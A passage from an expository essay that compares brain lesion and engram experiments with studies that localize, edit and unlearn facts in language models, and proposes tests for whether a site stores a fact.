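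*Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) recounts that in 1950, after 33 years of research and theory, Lashley concluded that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex rather than localized. He also rejected the idea that a memory trace is an isolated connection through the cortex from an input to an output. A Macmillan psychology textbook quotes his summary that the work had yielded much information about "what and where memory is not".

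Distributed encoding would produce this pattern, because the amount of tissue removed would then matter more than its location. But the psychologist Walter Hunter offered another possible explanation for the maze results, that rats use several senses in a maze. Damage to any sensory area would then remove one useful source of information, so lesions in different places would cause similar deficits for different reasons.

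Lashley answered that rats that were already blind when they learned a maze still did much worse after losing their visual cortex. This is good evidence that the visual cortex does more than process visual input. But it does not show that part of the maze memory was stored there, because the damage could have disturbed other regions or impaired a more general ability that the rats needed for the task.

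Lashley's lesions were also too coarse to show whether a memory depended on most of the neurons in an area or on a small fraction scattered across it. Removing a piece of cortex would take away roughly the same share of the memory in both cases. The result is therefore evidence against storage in one small piece of cortex, but not against storage in relatively few scattered cells.

### Regions that can replace each other

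The brain also has regions that can compensate for each other's loss. Bell and Bultitude describe how the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus both contribute to eye movements. An animal that loses one has a temporary deficit, but the deficit lasts if it loses both. Lesioning each region alone would make both look dispensable in the long run.

Many neuroscientists call this *degeneracy* and use "redundancy" for something else. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with lifting a cup. Being able to use either hand is degeneracy, while using both hands when one is enough is redundancy. Degeneracy explains why two lesions together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

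Such regions are hard to find in groups of patients. Suppose a deficit appears only when regions A and B are both damaged, and that of 100 patients, 40 have damage to A alone, 40 to B alone, and 20 to both. Only 20 of the 60 patients with damage to A have the deficit. As Moore and colleagues point out, each patient who has damage to one region but no deficit counts as evidence against that region's involvement.

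When a function needs both region A and region B, damage to one can mask the effect of damage to the other. If 30 patients have damage to A alone and 30 to B alone, all 60 will have the deficit, but A is intact in half of them. An analysis that tests one region at a time will therefore underestimate the effect of damage to each.

#### Sharing the credit

Zavaglia and colleagues approach this problem with the *Shapley value*, which economists use to divide a group's earnings among its members. Regions are the members, and performance is what they earn. Let $v(S)$ be the brain's performance when only the regions in the set $S$ are intact. The Shapley value of region $i$ is

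$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the $n$ regions of a completely damaged brain are restored one by one in some order $R$, and let $S_i(R)$ be the set of regions restored before $i$. The formula averages the improvement from restoring region $i$ over all possible orders.

Suppose that either of two regions, A and B, is enough for perfect performance, scored as 1, and that performance with neither is 0. If we restore A first, performance rises by 1, and restoring B adds nothing. If we restore B first, the reverse happens. Averaged over the two orders, each region gets a value of ½, whereas lesioning either one alone in an intact brain would have no effect. The table compares this case with two others.

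| Arrangement | Loss from lesioning A alone | Value of A | Value of B | Value of relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | none present |
| Both A and B are needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | none present |
| Either is enough, through a shared relay | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The first two arrangements are opposites, but the regions get the same values. To tell them apart, one also needs to measure how the regions interact:

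$$I = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction between two regions is −1 when either one is enough for a function and 1 when both are needed. Zavaglia and colleagues' method can measure such interactions as well as each region's individual contribution.

In the third arrangement, the relay gets four times as much credit as either store. This is fair, because performance depends more on the relay than on either store. The Shapley value can correct a ranking that redundancy has distorted, but it does not show which regions supply the information, because it measures contributions to performance.

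The method also needs a great deal of data. Zavaglia and colleagues used scans and symptom scores from 148 stroke patients and divided each hemisphere into eight regions. Eight regions have 256 combinations of intact and damaged, but there were only 77 cases for the left hemisphere and 72 for the right. They trained a statistical model on these cases to predict the scores for all 256 combinations. Their preferred model predicted scores from weighted sums over the damaged regions, which may miss cases where one region compensates for damage to another. An experimenter studying a language model could measure all 256 combinations of eight sites directly.

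### Memories that return after amnesia

Someone with amnesia may have lost a memory or may only be unable to retrieve it. Damage to connections between brain regions can cause amnesia as readily as damage to a region that stores memories. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes severe memory deficits after lesions to the fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus with deeper brain structures. The fornix carries signals between regions, so these deficits are no reason to think it stores memories.

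An ordinary memory test cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the animal behaves the same way in both cases. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* describes how Susumu Tonegawa's group solved this problem in mice. They used a genetic method to make neurons active during learning produce a light-sensitive protein. They could later activate those neurons, called *engram cells*, by shining light into the brain.

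The mice first received foot shocks in a distinctive box. Immediately afterwards, some of them were given anisomycin, a drug that blocks the production of proteins and disrupts the formation of lasting memories, while others received salt water. The experimenters then tested them over three days:

- On the first day, the untreated mice froze in fear when they returned to the box. The treated mice froze much less.
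- On the second day, in a different box, both groups froze when light activated the engram cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. The amount of freezing was similar in the two groups, and neither froze when the light was off.
- On the third day, the treated mice were back in the original box and still showed amnesia.

Mice that had been in the box without receiving shocks did not freeze under the light. The freezing therefore depended on something the mice had learned, and the light did not simply frighten them.

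The experimenters also found that engram cells in untreated mice had stronger incoming connections than neighbouring cells and more dendritic spines, the small outgrowths that receive many of these connections. These differences were absent in treated mice. But in both groups, engram cells in the dentate gyrus were more likely to connect to engram cells in the next area of the hippocampus than to other cells there. Ryan, one of the experimenters, argues in *Where is the engram* that the strength of connections determines how accessible a memory is, and that weakening them need not destroy the memory. In the original report, the group proposed that the pattern of connections between engram cells may store the memory.

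*Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2018) calls traces of this kind silent engrams. There is similar evidence for other kinds of forgetting. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, mice received shocks at 17 days old and forgot them, as young mice normally do. Activating the tagged cells at 63 days made these mice freeze, whereas mice that had never received shocks did not.

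#### What the light restores

The experiment is strong evidence against the fourth premise. The drug changed the cells and removed the behaviour, but the brain still held enough information to produce the behaviour again. Edited language models that return to their old answers when Holmov and colleagues' mask is applied provide similar evidence.

This result is much weaker evidence that the engram cells themselves store the memory. They may instead identify the box to other parts of the brain, which store its association with the shock. Activating the cells would then cause those other parts to retrieve the association. The control mice cannot rule this out, because without shocks they would have no association elsewhere to retrieve. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* lists a study in which silencing engram cells in the dentate gyrus during recall reduced the fear response, but this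 would happen whether the cells stored the memory or only identified the box.

Alternatively, the drug may have weakened the memory without erasing it. The dose was low enough for neurons to keep making the light-sensitive protein, so it did not stop all protein production. Direct stimulation might activate a weakened memory strongly enough to cause freezing, even if the sight and smell of the box could not. This would still be a failure of retrieval, but the stored memory would not have survived intact.

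According to *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, optogenetic stimulation also changes the excitability of other neurons in the region, so selective activation of engram cells cannot fully explain the improvements the stimulation causes. The results also depend on the pattern of stimulation. Stimulating engram cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, brought the memory back at four light pulses a second but not at twenty. Failing to restore a memory this way is therefore poor evidence that the memory is gone.

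Experiments that repair the path to a memory are more informative about retrieval than those that bypass it. *Optogenetics* describes an experiment that used light to strengthen the connections leading into engram cells in mice with a condition resembling early Alzheimer's disease. This restored both the density of dendritic spines and the mice's long-term memory. The treatment contained no information about the original event, so that information must have survived somewhere.

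### Where lesion evidence is strong

A scan may show that a brain region becomes active during a task, but the activity may make no difference to performance. If a lesion in that region reliably impairs performance, the region matters to the task in some way, which recordings of activity alone cannot show. In *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023) describe such damage as sufficient to cause the impairment. Damage elsewhere may also cause it.

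It is more controversial whether a lesion can show that a region is *necessary* for an ability. Seghier and Price discuss the biologist Paul Grobstein's argument that it cannot. He argues that if an animal can still perform a task after a lesion, the remaining circuit is adequate for the task, but if the animal fails, the remaining circuit may still be adequate and the damage may have disturbed it. The Sprague effect is an example of the second case.

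Seghier and Price think that this goes too far. They accept the argument where patients recover, or where different people use different regions for the same task. But they allow that one can infer necessity if a deficit is permanent and follows the same damage in every patient. They mention small lesions to the brainstem and to the corticospinal tract as examples. Even in these cases, necessity does not imply storage. The corticospinal tract is necessary because it carries commands for movement from the cortex to the spinal cord.

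Lesion evidence is also stronger when an independent method identifies the same place. Joutsa and colleagues describe a study of 11 patients whose tremor improved after accidental brain damage. The lesions were in different places, but all belonged to one connected circuit with a hub in the thalamus. Surgeons were already treating tremor before this study by destroying or electrically stimulating that hub, and a randomized trial has confirmed that destroying it with focused ultrasound relieves tremor.

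In animals, experimenters can rule out some alternative explanations by choosing the method and timing of a lesion. Bell and Bultitude explain that removing tissue by suction also cuts fibres that pass through the area, whereas certain toxins kill the neurons and spare those fibres. If only suction causes a deficit, damage to the passing fibres is the likely cause. Experimenters can also make the lesion before or after an animal learns a task. A region that matters only during learning is unlikely to store the finished memory.

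### Limits of the comparison

Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, compare memory experiments in brains and language models. They conclude that language models are ahead in experimental access, not in memory itself. Researchers can make a lasting change to one chosen association in a language model. They can do this only partly in rodents, and they cannot do it with high precision in humans or monkeys. In all of these systems, they still cannot delete one memory without affecting related ones, or trace the complete path from a representation to complex behaviour.

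Experimenters have greater access to language models than to brains, which removes many of the practical problems of lesion studies. Strokes follow the blood supply, so they often damage neighbouring regions together, and researchers may be unable to separate the effects. Patients also differ in their anatomy, age and medical history, and a surgeon cannot restore the tissue to try a different lesion. In a language model, an experimenter can ablate exactly one neuron, run the same prompt again, restore the neuron and ablate another.

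The logical problems of lesion studies also apply to language models. Salehjahromi and colleagues argue that a strong causal effect in a language model may reveal an important step in a distributed process rather than a place where the fact is stored. Jonas and Kording had all the experimental advantages with their processor that researchers have with a language model, and their lesions still suggested functions that the transistors did not have.

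Brains can reorganize to compensate over much longer periods than language models can. A language model's backup heads respond within the same run, and its weights stay fixed, so it cannot recover further over the following weeks. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, songbirds whose inhibitory neurons had been permanently muted in one circuit sang abnormally for 30 to 90 days and then recovered a song very similar to the original, though some of their brain activity remained abnormal.

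Brains can also respond immediately, so the difference is not absolute. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment that tagged the 6% of CA1 neurons that had been active while mice were in a place associated with cocaine. Silencing these neurons immediately activated a different group that had been quiet. This resembles a dormant backup switching on, although the new activity did not preserve the old behaviour. The experimenters used the new activity to give the place a neutral association, and the mice lost their preference for it.

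Salehjahromi and colleagues warn that a result from a language model can suggest a hypothesis about the brain but is not evidence for it. The same applies in reverse, so the Sprague effect gives no reason to expect that GPT-J contains anything like a superior colliculus. Only the form of the counterexample carries over, which is that damage to part of a system can have a large effect even though that part does not supply what was lost.

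Experimenters also know every weight of an open language model, whereas nobody has a comparable record of the connections in a human brain and their strengths. A complete record still has to be interpreted, as Jonas and Kording found with their wiring diagram. But with one, an experimenter can feed a chosen input to a single layer and calculate exactly what its weights add, which is much more direct evidence about storage than the size of a deficit.

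## Evidence that bears on where a fact is stored

Nobody knows which of GPT-J's weights store the Space Needle's location, so nobody can check whether a localization method has found the right ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting new information in weights they choose, then testing whether a method finds those weights.

### Planting information in chosen weights

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used four models and the definitions of 156 things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models had been trained on older text. For each definition, they took a fresh copy of the model and randomly chose 1% or 0.1% of the columns in its MLPs' second matrices. They trained only those columns, freezing every other weight, until the model had memorized the definition. Each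 column determines what one MLP neuron adds to the residual stream, so a localization method can find the trained columns by finding their neurons.

Of the five methods tested, one ranks neurons by their activations, one ablates them one at a time, and one is the gradient-based search for knowledge neurons. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, train a mask over all the neurons together to keep as few as possible while the model still produces the text.

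All five methods did far better than chance, and the masks did best. When the definition occupied 0.1% of the columns, Hard Concrete's top 0.5% of neurons included more than 80% of the correct ones in three of the four models, compared with 0.5% for a random choice. However, that list was five times as long as the true one, so even if it included every correct neuron, four-fifths of its neurons would be wrong.

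Ablation, gradients and masks all rely on intervention effects, so these effects can indicate where information is stored when conditions are favourable. The conditions here were very favourable. The frozen weights could not acquire a second copy of the definition, and the search was limited to MLP neurons, so an attention head could not be wrongly identified as the storage location.

### Deleting text learned in pretraining

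Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on text that the models had memorized in pretraining, such as quotations, web addresses and mailing addresses. They ablated the neurons that each method selected for one passage, then measured how much less accurately the model reproduced that passage and other memorized passages. The table gives the average drops in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating 0.5% of the neurons.

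| Method | GPT-2 XL, target passage | GPT-2 XL, other passages | Pythia 6.9B, target passage | Pythia 6.9B, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| One-at-a-time ablation | 46.1 | 4.8 | no result | no result |
| Knowledge-neuron search | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

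The methods that deleted passages best were also broadly the best at finding planted definitions. Chang and colleagues conclude that both benchmarks measure the same underlying ability. That gives some reason to trust the deletion results, but ablating neurons that only relay a passage would delete it just as well as ablating the neurons that store it. The masks may do best on both benchmarks because they evaluate neurons together. The ablation results support this explanation, since the effects of removing single neurons did not reliably predict the effect of removing many.

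The selected neurons were not specific to one passage either. Ablating the neurons selected for one mailing address often damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible showed similar overlap. Either the selection method was imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages, and the deletion benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

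### Reading an edit from the weights

A weight edit also plants information in a network, and researchers can look for that information without running a prompt about the edited fact. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made hundreds of separate ROME edits, each altering one matrix. They inserted the altered matrices into a model one at a time and trained some of its other weights so that the model would output the edit's new object, always from the same meaningless input. On edits not used in training, GPT-2 XL named the right object 99% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B did so 91% of the time. Accuracy was almost as high on relations absent from training.

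Researchers could also reverse edits using only the edited matrix. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size. In GPT-2 XL, the largest of these closely matched the change ROME had made. Removing the 11 largest restored the model's original output for 94.5% of edits. The best results were about 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3 and 63% in Qwen2.5.

As the two-fact matrix showed, a ROME edit erases the layer's old output for the subject's key. If this reversal restores the old answer, the information must come from other layers, or from this layer's response to hidden vectors that differ slightly from the key. But as with Holmov and colleagues' mask, the restored output may not have been a stored fact.

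#### Why planted information can be easier to find

ROME makes one large change to one matrix, and Youssef and colleagues attribute their accuracy mainly to the new object's exaggerated presence in that matrix. Pretraining makes many small updates to every weight, for many facts at once, so a fact learned that way may not stand out. The planted definitions were also easier to find because the experimenters trained a small set of columns on a single sentence until almost no error remained. Most methods found the definitions more easily when fewer columns held the text.

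*LACUNA* used a procedure closer to pretraining. It trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of general text and personal details of invented people. It divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while general text could change any weight. The assignment left almost no detectable trace, as a classifier trained to recognize the assigned weights scored 0.485 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 0.438 for guessing.

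Three unlearning methods were then used to try to remove half of the groups' details, and each was scored on whether it had mainly changed the weights where those details were planted. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from that set shows more sign of change than a randomly chosen weight outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method scored 0.515, even though it suppressed the addresses in the model's output almost as well as a method that was given their location.

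The informed method scored 0.915, as expected, because it could change only the right weights. More usefully, the model it produced leaked the fewest email addresses after retraining on other people's details, which suggests that changing the right weights makes forgetting last longer. However, the informed method used a different training objective from the others, so location may not explain the whole difference. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the best ordinary method resisted retraining equally well.

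Planting can also make information harder to find. In ordinary training, the weights with the largest gradients tend to change most, and a gradient-based unlearning method may later target those same weights. Assigning information to weights at random removes that link. The low scores in *LACUNA* therefore do not show that the same methods would be as inaccurate at locating naturally learned facts.

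### Editing where a fact enters the representation

Localization seems more useful when used to find the layers where a fact enters the subject's representation, rather than the sites with the largest effect on the output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* compared the two approaches in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts about which sport an athlete plays.

The experimenters trained classifiers to read the sport from each layer's activations. The classifiers became much more accurate between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the place where the model looks up the sport. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such classifiers, so for those facts the experimenters first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, then the MLPs that affect the answer through those components.

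They then trained the model to forget the sport of every basketball player while changing only the selected components. The table shows how often the model still gave the right sport.

| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
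| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole network | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |

Training the components that attribution patching selected produced perfect forgetting on the original prompt, but the model could still answer most of the multiple-choice questions. Training the fact-lookup MLPs removed the answer in both formats, and training the whole network did so nearly as well. Most of the gap between fact lookup and the two tracing methods is therefore due to the tracing methods' poor selection of components.

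Editing the fact-lookup MLPs had a clearer advantage when the experimenters edited the model to assign a false sport to each of 16 or 64 athletes. Only these edits generalized well to multiple-choice questions, where they produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits guided by causal tracing or spread over the whole network.

#### Relearning the old facts

The experimenters also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. If an edit has only hidden the facts, this retraining may also restore facts that were left out of it. The models recovered up to 63% of the left-out facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup MLPs.

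A model that had lost these facts and guessed among the three sports would be right about 33% of the time. A score of 20% suggests that the false sport still had an advantage after retraining. A strong override could produce this result without erasing anything. Edits to random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole network also gave competitive results, so resistance to relearning was not unique to edits at the fact-lookup site. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7%, wherever the edit was.

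In further tests, classifiers could still identify the true sport almost perfectly from some early layers after edits guided by causal tracing, but much less accurately after edits to the fact-lookup MLPs. Part of this difference arises because the edits guided by causal tracing were often in later layers, and an edit cannot change the activations of earlier layers.

#### Later evidence on localized unlearning

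Later results are less favourable to localization. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used controlled experiments to test whether finding and changing specific parameters is an effective way to remove knowledge, and concluded that it is not. In *LACUNA*, the two methods that edit only selected components did no better at finding planted weights when the experimenters considered only those components. However, *LACUNA* did not test fact-lookup editing, so it does not refute the multiple-choice results for athletes.

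### Tests for a claimed storage site

No single experiment in this literature can establish that a site stores a fact, but several together can rule out most alternative explanations. The table lists six tests, the result expected if the site stores the fact, and what each test can and cannot rule out.

| Test | Expected if the site stores the fact | Explanation it counts against | Explanation it leaves |
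|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the intervention at random sites of equal size | Random sites work much less well | Almost any site would do | The site is an address or a relay |
| Ablate the site together with possible backups | The backups add little to the damage | Other sites hold copies or repair the loss | The site is an address or relay with no substitute |
| Ask for the fact in other formats | The answer changes in all of them | The site is a relay or read-out for one format | All formats share the same address or relay |
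| Check consequences of the fact and other facts about the subject | The consequences change and the other facts do not | The site identifies the subject, or the edit promotes one word everywhere | The site is a relay for this fact |
| Retrain on related facts | The old answer returns no faster than the network learns a comparable new fact | The old fact survived elsewhere | The edit still outweighs the old fact |
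| Move the site's weights between versions of the network from before and after learning | The fact moves with the weights | The site is a relay that already existed | The network learned an address or relay along with the fact |

The last test can distinguish the store from the relay in the toy network, which ablation could not do. Suppose that before training on the fact, the store adds 0 to the margin and the relay already works, and that after training, the store adds 6. Copying the store's new weights into the earlier network raises the margin from −3 to 3. Copying the relay's weights changes nothing, because they are the same in both versions.

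If the network learned the relay and the fact together, copying either site alone leaves the margin at −3, while copying both raises it to 3. An experimenter would then know that the two sites together supply the answer, but not which one holds the fact. Training can also change a site's weights for reasons unrelated to the fact, so the experimenter should check that copying the weights does not transfer many other facts too.

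Even without an earlier version of the network, researchers can look for traces of a fact in the weights. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues convert parameter vectors into scores for words to find vectors that encode particular concepts. They argue that tests of unlearning should check whether these vectors have changed. This method examines the weights directly, but a vector that promotes words about a concept could also belong to a component that reads out the information rather than storing it.

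### The tests applied to the athletes' sports

Some of the tests support the claim that the fact-lookup MLPs in *Mechanistic Unlearning* store which sport each athlete plays. Of the remaining tests, some gave results against the claim and others have not been run on these MLPs.

Edits to the fact-lookup MLPs worked better on multiple-choice questions than edits to random MLPs with the same number of parameters, so something about those layers matters. On relearning, however, edits to the random MLPs were competitive.

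A joint intervention should include attention. The experimenters found attention heads after layer 2 that affect how well a classifier can read the sport from the activations. They left these heads out of the site because earlier studies had identified MLPs as the main contributors. If ablating the heads and MLPs together did much more damage than expected from their separate effects, the MLPs could not be the only store.

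The best evidence that the fact-lookup MLPs store the facts comes from changing the question format. After training on these MLPs, the model gave the right sport on only 11.0% of multiple-choice questions about basketball players, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The MLPs therefore matter in more than one question format. But they could still be identifying the athlete while the sport is stored elsewhere, because a model that cannot tell which athlete a question is about will fail in every format.

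Asking the edited model about related facts could settle this. If an edit changes a basketball player's sport to baseball, the model should also change its answers about the player's league and equipment, but not about the player's birthplace. If the birthplace changes too, the edit has probably damaged the model's representation of the player's identity. The study checked for side effects on other athletes and general knowledge, so its results can't distinguish these two cases.

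The relearning results add little support, because a persistent false answer could explain the low recovery, and recovery was about as low for random MLPs. A better control would measure how quickly the same model learns the sports of invented athletes.

Comparing weights before and after learning requires a model with published training checkpoints, such as OLMo. An experimenter could find a checkpoint that recognizes an athlete's name but cannot yet give the athlete's sport, then copy in the fact-lookup MLPs from a later checkpoint. If the model then gave the right sport, but still failed when other layers of the same size were copied instead, that would be strong evidence that those MLPs store the fact. Because the earlier checkpoint already recognized the name, it would be less likely that the copied weights had supplied only a way to look up a fact stored elsewhere.

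The evidence supports the claim that these MLPs help supply the sport across several question formats. It does not yet show whether they store the association between athlete and sport or process the athlete's name so that other parts of the network can look up the sport.

### The possibility that there is no smaller site

All six tests assume that there is a site to find. A fact might instead have no storage site smaller than the whole network.

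The strongest form of this view predicts that any two large enough sets of weights of the same size matter about equally to a fact. The deletion benchmark counts against this, because ablating neurons chosen by Hard Concrete did a great deal of damage, while ablating the same number of random neurons did almost none.

A weaker form is that some weights matter more than others, but no boundary separates those that store the fact from those that do not. Several results fit this. For example, Chang and colleagues compared ablating about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers of GPT-2 XL with ablating the same number in one layer. Spreading the ablations erased more of a passage than concentrating them in any layer except the first. Ablating neurons in the first layer also badly damaged other passages.

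Larger sets of neurons were also less specific to their passage. When Hard Concrete selected 0.1% of the neurons in Pythia 6.9B, accuracy fell 7.7 times as much on the target passage as on the others. At 0.5%, the ratio was only 3.9. The method did not clearly find all of one passage and nothing else at any size. In GPT-2 XL, though, the ratio fell only from about 14 to 12. Long passages also may not be stored in the same way as single facts. Bayazit and colleagues found masks that suppressed the same facts but shared few weights, which also fits the weaker view.

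A defender of the no-site view needs to show that no small set of weights supplies what distinguishes this fact from others. Showing that recall requires the rest of the network is not enough, since that is true even of planted definitions.

Copying weights between checkpoints could test whether a fact is spread across many weights. Evidence for this would be that no small set of weights transferred the fact to a network that lacked it, and that accuracy rose gradually as the experimenter copied more weights. A small set that transferred the fact and little else would be evidence against it, especially if repeated searches kept finding the same set. Failing to find a small set would be weaker evidence than finding one, because the search might have missed it.

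Researchers can plant a whole definition in a random 0.1% of the columns in a model's MLPs, so a small set of weights can hold a fact. This doesn't show that pretraining stores facts that way. *LACUNA* acknowledges that ordinary models may not store memories in very localized form, and suggests that developers who train on sensitive data confine that data to chosen weights from the start.
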